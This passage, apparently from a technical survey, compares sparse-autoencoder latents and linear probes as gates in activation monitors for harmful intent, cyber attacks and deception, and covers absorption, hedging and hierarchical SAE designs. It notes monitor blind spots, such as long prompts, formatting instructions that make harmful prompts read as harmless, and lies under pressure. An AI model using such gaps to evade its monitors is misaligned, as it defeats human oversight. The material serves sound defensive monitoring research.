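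That figure assumes that the two gates miss different cases, which absorption makes doubtful. Chanin and colleagues think the latent for "short" had probably absorbed other concepts related to the word besides "starts with S". Their argument about the L1 penalty also supports this. If a child has two parents, and all three are represented by perpendicular directions with a strength of 1, three separate latents add 3 to the penalty. One latent that writes all three directions adds only √3 (about 1.73), even if its decoder column has a fixed length of 1. This reduction is larger than with a single parent, but getting all of it requires both parents to be silent, so both gates would stay shut on the same inputs.

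The same reasoning applies to a parent and a grandparent. If the narrowest latent has absorbed both, their two gates miss the same occurrences, so the second gate adds no further misses.

A second parent is more useful if it accompanies the child often but not always. In the toy model where the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still had an activation of 0.67 when both were present. A gate with a threshold below 0.67 therefore opens on 95% of the child's occurrences. A better dictionary would not recover the other 5%, because the parent is absent from them.

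### Gates that look at a whole text

An operator can also open the gate for a whole text, rather than one token at a time, as soon as the parent's latent fires on any token, and then run the child detectors on every token. This form of pooling can let an absorbed child's detector run even when the parent's latent doesn't fire on the child's own token. A message about phishing, for example, probably contains other terms to do with cyber attacks, such as "malware" or "stolen password". If the parent's latent has an independent 50% chance of firing on each such term, the gate opens 50% of the time for a text with one of them and 97% of the time for a text with five.

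Only the other words help open the gate. If the parent's latent never fires on "phishing", twenty mentions of that word help no more than one. In a live conversation, the word that opens the gate may also come late, so the operator has to keep the earlier activations to run the child detectors on them afterward.

Pooling also makes false alarms more common. If a parent's latent fires wrongly on one token in a thousand, at random, it opens the gate on about 10% of harmless texts of 100 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000 tokens. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain texts, so these percentages would be lower. Even so, a gate that opens on most long documents saves little computation. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also block the weak readings that partial absorption leaves behind. Averaging the readings over the text is no better for recall, because five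 readings of 1.0 in a text of 500 tokens average only 0.01.

SAE latents may suit this kind of pooling less well than other detectors. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) detects concepts from their strongest token activations and tries SAE latents as one source of scores. It suggests that the sparsity penalty may shrink the strongest activations and spread the evidence for a concept over more tokens. If so, a gate that requires one very strong activation could miss texts that a gate with a low threshold would pass. This explanation is untested and concerns concepts in general, not absorbed ones specifically.

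Pooling helps least with short inputs. A one-line request that mentions phishing once may contain no other token on which the parent latent for cyber attacks would fire. If the phishing latent has fully absorbed the parent on the phishing token, the gate stays shut for the whole request.

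## Latents and linear probes compared as gates

Absorption happens because silencing the parent's latent can lower the SAE's loss, whereas silencing a parent probe raises that probe's loss. In ordinary probe training, an example that carries the concept adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probe's predicted probability that the concept is present. If a "starts with S" probe assigns "short" a probability of 0.02, that example adds 3.9 to the loss, compared with 0.02 at a probability of 0.98. Adding a second probe for "short" changes neither number, because each probe has its own loss and there is no penalty when both fire. Training a cascade of probes therefore creates no incentive for absorption.

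However, the labels can create a similar gap. If phishing messages are labeled only "phishing", they become negative examples for "cyber attack", and the parent probe learns not to fire on them. A single classifier that must choose between the two labels has the same problem, because its probabilities add up to one and a high probability for "phishing" leaves little for "cyber attack". Avoiding this requires giving every example of a child concept its parent's label as well.

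The parent also has to be detectable in the child's activation, and it often is. Sakata and colleagues could usually recover a concept's parent with a linear map.

### Single latents against probes

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues compared a linear probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes' average F1. The latents came closest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 of the model, and 50 to 100 in the later layers. A higher L0 tends to raise recall and lower precision, so an operator who cares mainly about recall would choose a higher L0 than the one with the best F1 and accept more false alarms.

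One possible defence of the latents is that the language model might not represent "starts with S" as a single feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by using artificial activations with known features. They packed 16,384 features into 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a child occurs only when its parent does, and siblings never occur together. They trained SAEs of several designs, each with 4,096 latents, and scored each latent as a detector for the feature that best matched its decoder direction.

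The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic probes trained on the same kind of activations averaged an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. As in real models, a higher L0 raised the latents' recall and lowered their precision.

The two averages don't cover exactly the same features, because the probes' average is for the 4,096 most common ones and the latents' average is for whichever ones they matched. Besides absorption, feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features into one latent, could also contribute to the gap. The SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

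Harmful intent is closer to what a monitor would look for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect it in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks not in the training set.

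The linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Single latents did much worse and separated even the training prompts poorly. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the probe in some cases.

The SAE's reconstruction lost some of the signal. Smith and colleagues found that a probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new kinds of prompt than one trained on the original activation. With the SAE retrained on chat, the gap was 0.039. Combining more latents could not recover the lost signal.

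### Probes built on several latents

An operator with labelled examples could train a probe on several latents instead of relying on one. This gives up the latents' main advantage, needing no labels, but it might still produce a better gate. Smith and colleagues found that about five latents were enough to nearly match the ordinary probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but the ordinary probe generalised better to new kinds.

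*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, supports the same conclusion. It used 113 yes/no classification datasets, on subjects from news headlines to grammar. Its SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. Most tests used validation data to select the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result.

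With plenty of balanced data, the validation step chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with very few training examples, with positives as rare as 5%, or with up to half the labels randomly flipped. According to the paper, they beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets.

A latent for mentions of living rooms had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on their French translations. It did not fire at all on the French phrase for "living room". A gate on this latent would look almost perfect in an English test but would probably block most French text about living rooms.

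In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported a result more favourable to latents in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, classifiers built on latents did about as well as those built on raw activations, or slightly better. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, the classifiers built on latents scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those built on raw activations. Classifiers built on raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The researchers described the work as preliminary and recommended raw activations where accuracy matters most.

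Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that their results were less favourable than Anthropic's because the Anthropic test covered a single task and may have used a weak baseline. Both classifiers in that test took maximum values across all the tokens in a prompt. This suits latents, many of which stand for one concept, but not the entries of a raw activation, which usually mean little individually. On 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes pooled in this way beat an ordinary last-token probe 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary method could also learn which tokens to weight most, so much of the apparent advantage came from using the whole text.

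Results for such combinations still conflict. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations when inference compute is limited. But the favourable results all concern trained classifiers, which, unlike a gate on one parent latent, can give weight to a child's latent when the parent's latent is inactive.

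### Marks and Nanda on what the tests measure

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating the DeepMind results as evidence about how well SAEs decompose activations. Marks thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. If they don't, even a perfect SAE, with a latent for every concept, might not produce probes that generalise better.

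Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied to Marks that the probing experiment was only one reason for losing confidence in SAEs. Other attempts to use them for practical tasks had also failed, and researchers had found faults such as absorption and missing features. Nanda would have accepted a score slightly below the probe's, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

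Later evidence supports part of each position. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some components held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a sparse-probing test, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A test that barely separates the two is a poor measure of decomposition, as Marks argued. *SynthSAEBench* supports Nanda's suspicion about the SAEs themselves. The correct features in that benchmark were known and linear, but the latents still detected them less accurately than probes did.

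A gate has to detect one chosen concept on new inputs, which is close to what these tests measure. An operator can therefore use the scores to choose a gate without settling this dispute about why some are low.

### How a parent probe can still miss a child

A parent probe learns its concept from collected examples. If phishing is rare among them, missing it adds little to the loss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 positive examples are phishing messages and the probe assigns each a probability of 0.1. Together, these misses add only 0.023 to the average loss on positive examples. Unlike SAE training, probe training does not reward such misses, but a loss this small does little to correct them.

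*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) reports an older example. Performance could differ by up to 20% on clinically important groups of cases hidden within a broader label, and the affected groups were often rare or hard to distinguish. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) attributes such failures to training for average performance, and gives the example of a model that does well overall but consistently labels one rare, dangerous kind of lesion as benign.

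A child that is entirely absent from the training data is a harder case. The probe may have learned the parent partly from directions that belong to the other children. As an illustration, suppose every positive example contains a general direction with strength γ and a direction for its own kind with strength 1. All these directions are perpendicular, and negative examples contain none of them. If the probe has the smallest weights that give every positive training example a score of 1, and training covered $n$ equally common kinds, a new kind scores

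$$s = \frac{n\gamma^2}{n\gamma^2 + 1}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe detects the new kind only if $n\gamma^2$ exceeds 1. For γ = 0.5, training on two kinds gives a score of 0.33, which is a miss, and training on ten kinds gives 0.71. Under these assumptions, collecting more examples of the same two kinds would not help.

A general probe can perform unevenly, as deception detectors show. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe trained on simple factual statements, with instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive. Its ROC-AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had been told to lie, but only 0.374 on lies told under pressure. A score below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

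| Probe | Average ROC-AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General deception probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, from 23 training prompts aimed at particular behaviours | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues chose the probes in the last row after seeing the results, so 0.797 is a ceiling rather than an expected score. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the signal on nearly every dataset, and the general probe learned a direction that missed some of it.

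*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern. Probes transferred to three new deception tasks scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, while probes trained on those tasks scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. In both papers the weak results came from the training examples, which an operator can change without retraining a dictionary.

Even a few examples of a rare child may be useful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positives. For spam, using 1,750 negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised recall at a 1% false alarm rate by an average of 0.093 among the five best probes. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model worked about as well as doubling them with real ones, but ten or twenty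 times as many synthetic examples made the probes worse. Each probe was trained for one concept, and the experiment did not test whether adding a few examples of a child to a large training set for its parent would correct the parent probe's misses.

### Thresholds, long inputs and layers

The choice of threshold can hide a failure that the probe's average score already obscures. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their Gemini cyber attack probes by minimising a weighted average of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable when a positive result may interrupt a harmless user, but a gate in front of more detectors needs nearly the opposite.

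Their results also show how much the kind of input matters. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

| Classifier | Short prompts | Long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
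| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most. The rolling version applies those weights within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a long harmless text cannot dilute a short attack. Only the version in the third row had long prompts in its training data.

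The simple probe in the first row missed nearly every attack in long prompts, yet its weighted error was only 6.2%, so a low weighted error is not enough reason to use a simple probe as a gate. Training an attention probe on long prompts fixed most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling design came close to the same result without long training prompts. In this case, how the probe combined tokens mattered as much as the training examples.

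The layer that a probe reads might also matter. *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026) found that specific concepts appeared in earlier layers than general ones in 61% to 78% of cases. If this holds for "phishing" and "cyber attack", and an operator reads all activations at the layer that is best for "phishing", "cyber attack" might not yet be clear there. The parent probe would then miss inputs that the child probe could detect.

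Almeida and colleagues located concepts by activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. For example, they could copy the activation for "bagel" into a prompt about the colour of a cherry and measure how much more likely the model became to answer "brown". They did this at every layer for animals, trees and foods in six models, then calculated each concept's average position as a weighted average of the five layers with the largest effects.

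This evidence about probes is indirect, because the layer where copying a noun changes an answer about its colour may not be the layer where a probe best detects "food". The order also varied between models and categories, and Almeida and colleagues call the evidence moderate. In the deception experiments, the choice among three layers explained only 2.7% of the variation in probe performance, compared with 70.6% for the instructions used in training. An operator can easily test the parent and child probes at several layers, so they don't need to rely on a general rule. The two probes can read different layers, as long as the system keeps the child's activation until the parent has fired.

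### Passing uncertain cases on

An ordinary gate drops every input that scores below its threshold. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. It treats a prompt as harmless only if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, $\tau_1$, reports an attack if the score is at or above the higher one, and passes prompts with scores in between to a second language model.

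Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, because the probe was more reliable on clear cases. Google has used the findings in deploying probes that detect cyber misuse in Gemini.

The same idea can work for parent and child concepts. An operator could set a low $\tau_1$ so that weak parent scores still trigger the child probes, and use a higher threshold for reporting the parent concept itself. However, the second model in the Gemini cascade performs the same classification task as the probe, whereas a phishing probe detects only one kind of attack and can't correct the parent's decision about other kinds.

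Two thresholds also don't help when the probe is confidently wrong. If an attack in a long prompt scores below $\tau_1$, the second model never receives it. The averaged linear probe in the table could therefore be a poor first stage even if the second stage is a very good language model. An operator has to choose $\tau_1$ from the scores for each important child and each kind of input, not just from the average attack score.

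### What latents can find without labels

Because an SAE needs no labels during training, its latents can reveal concepts that nobody thought to list. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, argues that weak results on known concepts should not discourage researchers from using SAEs to discover unknown ones. This advantage is smaller for a gate, because checking which cases a promising latent misses still requires labelled examples.

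Using SAEs for discovery can also improve linear probes. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated the two classes unusually well, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. A probe could have learned this difference instead of harmful intent, so they cleaned the data before the main comparison. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

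Bricken and colleagues found a similar fault with more serious consequences. In their synthetic data, requests for academic formatting were usually harmless, and a latent for such requests strongly influenced the classifier built on latents. When they added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both this classifier and the one built on raw activations classified almost all of them as harmless. Searching the raw activations for weaknesses produced a much less effective attack.

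Finding faults in a dataset does not always require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but later found that an ordinary probe could identify them too. They could also have found a punctuation fault in another dataset by looking at the tokens where a probe fired most strongly. An SAE with labelled latents is mainly a quicker way to search, especially if someone else has already trained it.

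Marks thinks latents could also be useful when nobody can collect examples that isolate the concept. For instance, it may be hard to build a dataset that separates a model reporting what it believes from a model reporting what its user believes, because the two answers usually agree. A suitable latent might distinguish them without one. Another commenter doubts that this problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

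Feature splitting could even be useful for assembling the training data of a cascade's parent probe. A wide dictionary that divides "cyber attack" among many narrow latents makes a poor parent gate, but looking through those latents can turn up kinds of attack missing from the data.

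## Training dictionaries whose general latents keep firing

Training an ordinary SAE rewards a general latent for not firing on more specific cases of its concept, whereas training a linear probe never rewards such misses. Several research groups have changed the architecture or loss of SAEs to remove that reward.

### Sharing weights between encoder and decoder

In the four-feature toy model of Chanin and colleagues, absorption requires the parent latent's encoder direction to differ from its decoder direction. A tied SAE uses the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, so the two directions can't differ. Tying the weights is enough to recover all four features there, and the parent's latent fires whether or not the child feature is present.

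A short calculation shows why. In a tied SAE, the parent's latent can weaken on the child only if its direction tilts away from the child's. To keep the reconstruction exact, the child's latent has to tilt towards the parent by the same angle θ, and it then also fires when the parent is alone. The average L1 cost of the two latents is

$$p_{10}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) + 2\,p_{11}\cos\theta$$

where $p_{10}$ is again the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ that of parent and child together. With the toy model's values of 0.20 and 0.05, the cost rises from 0.30 with no tilt to 0.35 at 45 degrees, where the parent's latent would be silent on the child. Absorption no longer saves anything.

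The same formula suggests that tying does not fully solve the problem. If the child is present in more than about 41% of the parent's cases, the 45-degree arrangement has a lower loss than the clean one. For example, if the parent is present in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those, the loss is 0.57 for the 45-degree arrangement and 0.64 for the clean one. As the angle grows, the loss rises before it falls, so training that starts near the clean solution may stay there.

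Tying also makes reconstruction worse once features overlap. When ten features share nine dimensions, each direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the others. A tied SAE still recovers the features in that setting, but its reconstruction error is no longer zero. An untied encoder can cancel some of the overlap by using directions that differ from the decoder's, which a tied encoder cannot do. Real language models represent far more features than this, and nobody seems to have published absorption rates for tied SAEs trained on one.

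### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, left the encoder and decoder untied and changed the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. All of them train at once, and each has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come later:

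$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from dying, which means never firing again.)

In an ordinary SAE, the child's latent can make up for a parent latent that doesn't fire, but in a Matryoshka SAE it can't do so in any dictionary too small to contain it. Suppose the inner dictionary holds only the parent's latent, the outer one adds the child's, and both carry an L1 penalty with weight λ. If the parent's latent drops by δ when the child is present, the inner squared error grows by δ², while the two L1 terms together fall by 2λδ. The total loss is therefore lowest at δ = λ. With the λ of 0.00003 from the original toy model, the parent's latent would lose 0.003% of its strength, whereas in the ordinary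 SAE it lost all of it.

This protection depends on the parent being in an earlier group of latents than the child. If both are in the same group, every dictionary contains either both or neither, and the usual incentive to absorb remains.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the loss on a toy model with 20 features arranged in a tree, where each child appears only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the parents' latents stopped firing when a child was present. They kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE, which drew new dictionary sizes at random for every batch.

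A small language model trained on children's stories gave a similar result. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent still fired on the name.

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with inner dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Bussmann and colleagues compared them with six other designs on SAEBench. At an L0 of 40, the results for Matryoshka and batch TopK SAEs were:

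| | Matryoshka | Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Ordinary sparse dictionaries make especially poor gates at an L0 of 40, so a tenfold reduction there is very useful to an operator. The loss of two percentage points in reconstruction matters little, because a gate doesn't use the reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs also did better than batch TopK SAEs at every L0 on 35 classification tasks that tested single latents as detectors, with subjects such as professions, sentiment and news. They took about 50% longer to train.

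Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same combination of good detection and poor reconstruction on synthetic data. They also saw Matryoshka SAEs do worse at low L0, apparently because many latents died.

Using three dictionary levels instead of five improved reconstruction but worsened absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but made the latents harder to interpret and the reconstructions less useful to the language model. The effect on absorption fits the calculation, since fewer levels leave more parents in the same group as their children.

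The nested order also helps an operator find gates. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, Bussmann and colleagues found that the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active ones. An average latent in that group therefore fires on about 1% of tokens, and an average later latent on about 0.03%. A broad parent concept is more likely to be in the first group. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide competition between latents, so the operator can compute a gate from its encoder row alone.

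Keeping a parent's latent firing may stop its children's latents from firing. *HiPACE* (Zhang et al.) analyzes the case where each child adds its own part, of size α, to a shared parent direction. Once the parent's latent is fixed in the first level, firing a child's latent lowers the squared error by α² but adds a sparsity penalty λ, so the child's latent stays silent when λ exceeds α². If α² = 0.25, this happens when λ is above 0.25, whereas an ordinary SAE with two children present switches to a parent-only code at λ = 0.50. The argument assumes that the first latent lines up with the parent, which the loss alone does not guarantee. If that assumption holds, a cascade with child latents behind the gate could lose detections at the second stage, whereas child probes would be unaffected.

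### Feature hedging

A small inner dictionary has too few latents for all the features in the activations. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when a feature has no latent of its own, an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing part of that feature into the latent of a correlated feature.

Their simplest example is an SAE with a single latent. The parent feature is present on 25% of inputs, and the child on 20% of those. The latent should track only the parent, but after training, its encoder and decoder also contained the child's direction at about a quarter of the parent's strength.

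Minimising squared error explains the quarter. Ignore biases, and let the latent read and write one direction at an angle θ from the parent's, towards the child's. The error is lowest when the latent captures as much of the activations as possible, which means maximising

$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The maximum is at about 13 degrees, where the child's share is 0.24 times the parent's. A higher L1 penalty does not remove the mixture, because the child never appears without the parent, so the latent fires no more often than before. Tying the weights doesn't help either, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

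For a gate, hedging and absorption have nearly opposite effects:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Does the child have its own latent? | Yes | No |
| Worse in | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |
| Child's part in the parent's encoder | Negative | Positive |
| Reading of the parent's latent on the child | Lower or zero | Higher |

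At 13 degrees, the latent activates at 0.97 on the parent alone and 1.20 when the child is also present. Hedging therefore makes the gate less likely to miss this child. It causes false alarms when the mixed-in concept can also occur without the parent. The latent would activate at 0.23 on that concept alone, which opens a gate with a threshold of zero but not one with a threshold of 0.3. Raising the threshold is safer here than in a dictionary with partial absorption, where it would also make the gate miss children.

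Hedging can cause misses too. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative share of the other. If cyber attacks rarely appear in texts about cooking, a hedged latent for cyber attacks would activate less on a malware request disguised as a recipe. This example is hypothetical, but Chanin and colleagues observed the negative share in their toy model.

To see whether hedging occurs in real dictionaries, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. They compared this shift with shifts along random directions, and trained a copy without the extra latents as a control. Hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but some remained at 65,536,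 the largest width they tried.

In one of these SAEs, the new latent responded to style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

The first level of the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is strong. A gate that uses a latent from that level is less likely to miss inputs containing its child features, but it may also fire on inputs its label doesn't cover.

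### Balancing hedging against absorption

Absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one, so the two can cancel. Chanin and colleagues multiplied the loss of each inner dictionary by a weight β. At β = 0, only the full dictionary's loss counts, so the result is an ordinary SAE. A very large β trains the inner dictionary as if the later latents did not exist.

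In a toy model with one parent feature and three equally common child features, β = 0 produced absorption and a very large β produced hedging. At β = 0.25 these effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which solutions are stable rather than which ones training reaches from a random start.

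When the children differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them. With three children that appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best compromise was a β of 0.17. The parent's latent then hedged slightly towards the most common child, and absorption remained for the rarest. This absorption would barely lower overall recall, because the rarest child appears in only 2% of the parent's cases.

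On Gemma 2 2B, they trained batch TopK Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 40 and five levels ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents, using ten random seeds per setting. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was that of the next level out multiplied by a fixed number. A multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

A multiplier of about 0.75 kept absorption low and was better than either on three measures: splitting, how well single latents worked as detectors, and how well removing a few latents disabled one classifier without harming others. Higher multipliers did better on a related test, which removes a misleading correlation from a classifier, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference. At 0.75, the innermost level has a weight of 0.75⁴, or 0.32, so a fairly small weight on the inner loss is enough to prevent most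 absorption.

A result from Bussmann and colleagues is consistent with this. They blocked the outer dictionaries' losses from changing the inner latents, which is equivalent to using a very large β. This reduced absorption at low L0 but made single latents worse detectors. An operator who selects a dictionary by its absorption score alone could therefore choose one that hedges badly.

### Building the gate into the dictionary

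Matryoshka training encourages a hierarchy but doesn't record which latent belongs under which. Muchane and colleagues built those links into the architecture. Their hierarchical SAE, which Hill and colleagues later adapted, keeps 32 top-level latents per token. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and has at most one latent firing at a time. For example, one top-level latent responded to marriage in general and had narrower latents under it for divorce and engagement.

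In an ordinary TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places. It frees none in the hierarchical SAE, because "dog" and the "corgi" latent below it together take one place, the same number that a separate top-level latent for corgis would take.

The gate rules out absorption only between a parent and the latents below it. A separate top-level "corgi" latent could still form, and the "dog" latent could then fail to fire on corgis, as in an ordinary SAE. There is still some incentive for this to happen, because the "corgi" latent would bring its own small SAE and could describe corgis in finer detail.

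The gate can also hide the parent's remaining misses. One way to check a cascade is to measure how often the parent's latent fires when a child's latent does. In a hierarchical SAE, that share is 100% by construction, because a child's latent can fire only when its parent's does. Even if the "dog" latent misses every corgi, the "corgi" latent stays silent too, so the misses aren't counted. Finding them requires labels from outside the dictionary.

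Muchane and colleagues did use outside labels, from SAEBench's first-letter test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The hierarchical SAEs had lower absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs, and their absorption grew more slowly with width. So training under the gate seems to prevent some absorption as well as hide some. But the SAEBench score doesn't show how often the parent's latent is inactive.

Their loss contributes to this result. It adds the top level's own error, weighted by 0.1, to the error of the whole SAE. This amounts to a two-level Matryoshka loss with a small weight on the inner level, so the test can't separate the effects of the gate and the loss.

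The hierarchical SAEs also reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs that used similar compute. They were somewhat more consistent across languages, a modest gain for an operator who wants one gate to work in several. For matching English and French sentences, the two sets of eight strongest latents differed by an average of 8.4 entries out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for ordinary SAEs.

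### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a full multi-level loss. Its latents form up to four layers. Each latent has at most one parent, in an earlier layer, and outputs zero whenever that parent does. The loss adds the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand training steps, the method moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly.

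They argue that firing whenever another latent does is not enough to make a latent its parent. One latent in their SAEs responded to words about times and dates, such as "today" and "morning". By the firing rule, its children included a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent fired very weakly on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of all tokens, so it seemed to be the parent of almost every other latent.

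Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, take its direction as the child's true concept $d^*$, and score a pair by

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both latents help to write the child's concept. The time latent scored well with its weekday children and badly with the political one.

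A gate needs only the firing rule, since even an unrelated parent that always fires would let the child's detector run. The reconstruction condition helps to screen out latents that fire on everything, which save no computation, and latents that fire weakly by accident, which would no longer open the gate once the operator raises the threshold.

The condition also explains why the multi-level loss matters. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, the child's latent can reconstruct the whole concept while the parent's latent only enables it to fire. In a simplified case with one parent and one child, Cao and colleagues show that the multi-level loss pushes the parent's direction towards the child's concept. An architecture with a gate but without the multi-level loss could therefore produce parent latents whose firing enables their children but doesn't reflect the parents' own concepts.

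In tests on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 latents and L0s from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had clearly less than TopK SAEs. With a smaller dictionary of 6,144 latents, the Tree SAE had less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose each latent to reconstruct what the earlier ones left over, had the best reconstruction but worse absorption than plain TopK SAEs. A hierarchical selection procedure therefore does not necessarily protect general latents, and good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE's latents will work well as gates.

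Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs and that some learned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition. A gate gets no signal from a dead child latent. Most of the evidence for Tree SAEs comes from one layer of a 2019 model, so it is more limited than the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

### Penalties on similar latents

When a child's latent absorbs a parent feature, its decoder direction moves toward the parent's. If the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, full absorption gives the two decoder directions a cosine similarity of 0.71. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises this similarity. At each step, it divides the latents at random into groups of 8,192, finds each latent's most similar neighbour within its group, and adds the squared similarity to the loss. Comparing latents only within groups keeps the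 extra computation small.

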